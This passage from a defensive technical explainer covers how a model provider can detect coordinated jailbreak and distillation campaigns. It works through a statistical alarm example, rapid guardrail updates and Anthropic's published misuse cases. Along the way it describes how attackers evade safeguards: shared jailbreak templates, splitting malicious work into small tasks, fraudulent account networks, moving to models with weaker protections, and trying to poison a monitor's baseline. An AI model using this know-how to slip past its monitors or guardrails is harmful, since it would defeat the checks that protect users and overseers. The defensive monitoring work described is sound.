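Mixing data from several sources gives a classifier another shortcut. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers on 18 datasets, six of which contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. The paper therefore also holds out one whole dataset at a time for testing.

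Malicious prompts make up 47% of that benchmark, compared with one conversation in 100,000 in the running example, so the monitor's precision would be far higher on the benchmark than on the provider's traffic. The test should therefore plant small campaigns and keep all the harmless traffic.

The planted prompts can also be too similar. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the published prompts for the SAA attack shared one request and differed mainly in their suffixes. They built another version with 850 different requests. A clustering monitor would find the original set unusually easily, so a provider that used it would overestimate its chance of catching a jailbreak that people use for many purposes.

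Removing holidays, product launches, logging faults and guardrail updates from the background traffic also makes a test easier, because these events cause most false alarms. The provider should leave them in and exclude each past campaign from the baseline only from the date its staff found it.

### From the first crossing to a decision

In the 14 days of counts used to compare the classical rules, CUSUM passes its threshold on day 13, with a sum of 122. Suppose the provider also has a chart for each topic, but none has raised an alarm because the extra flags are spread over ten topics. The details that follow are invented.

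The analysts first estimate when the change began. Day 5 is the best single guess, but it contributes only 31% of the evidence that the Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up over all possible starting days. Days 2 to 7 together contribute 85%, so the analysts look for possible causes anywhere in the first week.

The release log lists no guardrail or model update in that week. Because logs can be incomplete, the analysts also test the guardrail directly. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a suitable check for a probe whose alarm threshold stays fixed while the underlying model changes. The provider runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and counts how many reach the threshold, which requires no new labels. Comparing AUROC could miss a rise in false alarms. If an update raised every score by the same amount, the probe would rank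 prompts as before, but more harmless ones would reach the threshold.

Checking whether the guardrail has changed requires a large store of old prompts. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 would produce only about five flags, too few to reveal a 5% increase. The analysts re-score a full day of 800,000 conversations from before the alarm period. The current guardrail flags 401 of them, compared with 398 at the time, so it has hardly changed.

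The analysts next check traffic volume, which has averaged 803,000 conversations a day since day 5. That explains fewer than two of the roughly 24 extra flags a day. No product launched during the period, and a news story would probably have increased flags on one or two topics, not ten. To rule out a single heavy user, they count each account at most once a day, which reduces the nine-day surplus only from 212 flags to 205.

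The analysts then group the flagged conversations by wording instead of topic. One group contains 180 conversations from 165 accounts, and all of these conversations took place on day 5 or later. Chance easily explains the other 32 surplus flags, since the nine-day total has a standard deviation of 60.

An analyst reads 30 randomly chosen conversations from the group and finds the same jailbreak template in all of them. If fewer than 90% of the conversations in the group contained the template, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The analyst then puts other harmful requests into the template, as in the Active Monitoring method, and confirms that it works on the provider's current model.

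Now that the team knows the template's wording, they can search the traffic that the guardrail did not flag. They find 1,620 more prompts with the same template, bringing the total to 1,800, or 200 a day. The model gave harmful answers to 540 of the unflagged prompts. The search also raises the number of known accounts from 165 to about 835. Many of these accounts were opened in the same week and share payment methods, which suggests one operator.

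The provider has four main options:

- Closer review of the group carries little risk for harmless users, but the operator keeps sending 200 prompts a day while analysts read.
- A guardrail update would stop anyone who uses the template, including people who copy it later. It may also block some harmless prompts and takes time to test.
- Rate limits would barely affect this campaign, since each of its roughly 1,000 accounts sends about one prompt every five days. They would work better against an automated search, which might need 500,000 queries.
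- Account bans would remove most of the known operation at once. If the provider banned only the 165 flagged accounts, however, more than 800 would remain.

Here the provider blocks the exact template immediately, starts work on a broader guardrail update and bans the linked accounts together. If the 835 accounts instead belonged to unconnected people who had copied a prompt from a forum, the provider would rely more on the guardrail update, because banning them all for one attempt would be harsh and new users would keep arriving.

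If the analysts find no cause for the alarm, they should avoid resetting the sum to zero, because evidence of a real campaign would have to accumulate again. Over the next week, the sum will rise by about 70 if the campaign of 20 flags a day is real and fall by about 70 if the alarm was due to chance. These outcomes are 2.6 standard deviations apart, so another week of counts will often show which is true.

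### What each response does to the data

Each response changes the counts that the provider would use to judge whether it worked.

| Response | Likely effect on flags | What to do with the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review | None, although reviewers confirm more cases | Keep it running |
| Guardrail update | A jump while the operator keeps trying, then a fall | Start a new baseline |
| Rate limits | Fewer flags from heavy users | Re-estimate the mean and the dispersion |
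| Account bans | A fall, followed by a rise if the operator returns | Restart it at half the threshold |

If an updated guardrail flags 190 of the campaign's 200 daily prompts instead of 20, the total rises from about 420 flags a day to 590. Someone who did not know about the update might conclude that the campaign had grown, when the guardrail was catching more of it.

A fall in flags is equally ambiguous, because an operator can move to a less protected model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract cyber capabilities from Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the attempt. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another company's model because they considered the safeguards weaker. A provider should follow a campaign across all its own models, though it still can't track an operator who moves to another provider.

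The provider should restart the chart once the response has taken effect. If the provider restarts it on the day of the alarm, the continuing campaign will trigger another alarm. The provider should also exclude the campaign's days from future baselines. It makes sense to exclude a few days before the best estimate of the campaign's start as well, because it may have begun as early as day 2.

If the alarm came from a lasting but harmless change, such as a new product, the provider needs to restart the monitor with a new baseline instead of the old one. A person should approve the new baseline, since a patient attacker would want the provider to adopt one.

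### Updating the guardrail from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers concentrate on blocking new jailbreaks soon after their first use, since no defence had stopped all of them in advance. In the proposed method, a language model writes up to 1,000 variants of an observed jailbreak, aimed at different harmful requests. The developer then trains the guardrail on these variants together with harmless prompts.

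The researchers tested this on six attack strategies against three models, all now outdated. After the guardrail had seen one successful example of each strategy, the attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240. For modified versions of the strategies, it fell by a factor of more than 15. When the guardrail trained only on copies of the original examples, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when it also trained on the variants.

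They also had a language model write text-matching rules. With only one example per strategy, these rules cut the success rate of the original attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse against modified versions. A provider could use such a rule to block an exact template for a day or two while it trains a better guardrail.

Peng and colleagues assume that someone can recognise harmful answers after the model sends them, which is the part of the problem a campaign monitor is meant to solve. They also warn that a fast response may not be enough when a single answer could cause great harm.

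Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates a guardrail when prompts look unlike its training data. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers at an interval the user chooses, such as weekly or monthly. This lets it learn a widely shared method, but not one that a single operator keeps private.

The best evidence from production comes from Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, who describe a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. It works as follows:

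1. Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples based on them.
3. The system checks the examples and keeps all those that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easier ones.
4. It trains a new guardrail on the examples from this and all earlier rounds.
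5. It releases the new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. It handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would not help with a jailbreak spread over several messages.

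Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats. It never reacted to two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked like ordinary text. Sangfor's search for unfamiliar topics depends less on a prompt looking like an attack. It collects conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, groups them, and sends each group to staff once it contains 30 conversations.

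An update can lower the number of flags while improving the guardrail. Sangfor's original version flagged 67% of the harmless prompts in the role-play test, and the updated version flagged less than 2%. A provider with many role-play users would see its flags fall sharply, even though the new version caught slightly more of the attacks.

In the running example, the campaign produces 30 flagged examples in less than two days, so analysts have more than enough examples by the time of the alarm. Cutting the update time from 90 hours to 24 would prevent about 550 campaign prompts. The campaign sends 1,800 prompts before the alarm, so after that cut the provider would have more to gain from earlier detection than from an even faster update.

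Both Sangfor's system and *Persona Guardrail* require human review before a signal can change the defense. Ming and colleagues say that human confirmation makes Sangfor's system hard to poison with misleading examples. In *Persona Guardrail*, a suspicious signal can start an investigation but cannot change the active policy by itself. A separate model evaluates past conversations without access to the guardrail's decisions, and reviewers settle any disagreements between the two. The reviewers also check a sample of cases where the two agree, which can reveal errors both made.

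### The public record

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of campaigns against a deployed model. Many concern distillation, which is coordinated misuse but not strictly jailbreaking, although some of the prompts were designed to bypass measures that hide Claude's reasoning.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The DeepSeek accounts had identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced the campaigns to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms.

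Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider that analyses each model separately could mistake such a move for the end of one campaign and the start of another.

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, influence campaigns and biological misuse. The amount of detail available varies among the cases below.

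| Case | How Anthropic found it | Activity it observed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform serving virologists in unsupported countries | A classifier blocked a grant application about making a virus more dangerous | Dozens of researchers used the platform | Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator returned within days |
| Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside investigators | Daily content for a radio station | Anthropic removed the account and built automated detection |
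| Political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Batches of 50 posts over several sessions | Anthropic removed the account and built new detection |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Not stated | A month of activity on stolen access keys | Anthropic disrupted the operation |
| Distillation by Xiaomi | Not stated | More than 400,000 requests over 20 days | Anthropic disrupted the campaign |

The virology case shows why one blocked request can deserve a wider investigation. The classifier had stopped every exchange about the grant application, so a provider that looked only at individual conversations could have closed the case. Anthropic investigated further and found a service that hid its users' location and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

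Splitting up a task can also weaken safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests from an Iranian operator for openly malicious software, but refused less consistently when the operator split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A count of refusals would have recorded the direct attempts but missed much of the later work.

Besides banning accounts, Anthropic has built classifiers to detect distillation, shared technical details with other companies and authorities, and made some suspicious users verify their identity. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources as ways of finding misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) adds that investigators used Clio, summaries of large numbers of conversations, and classifiers.

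None of these accounts gives an alarm rule, a measured detection delay or a false alarm rate for campaign monitoring, and no other large laboratory appears to have published them. The reported durations don't show the detection delay. Twenty days of observed activity by Xiaomi does not mean that detection took 20 days, because Anthropic may have noticed the campaign earlier and watched it, or found older traffic afterwards. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours exclude the time before staff confirmed a threat.

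The published cases are also a selected group, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel examples, not as typical misuse, and campaigns that nobody found are missing. The two outside tips show that Anthropic did not find every campaign through its own systems, but these reports don't contain enough information to calculate what share it missed or to determine whether a CUSUM on its flag counts would have found any of them sooner.
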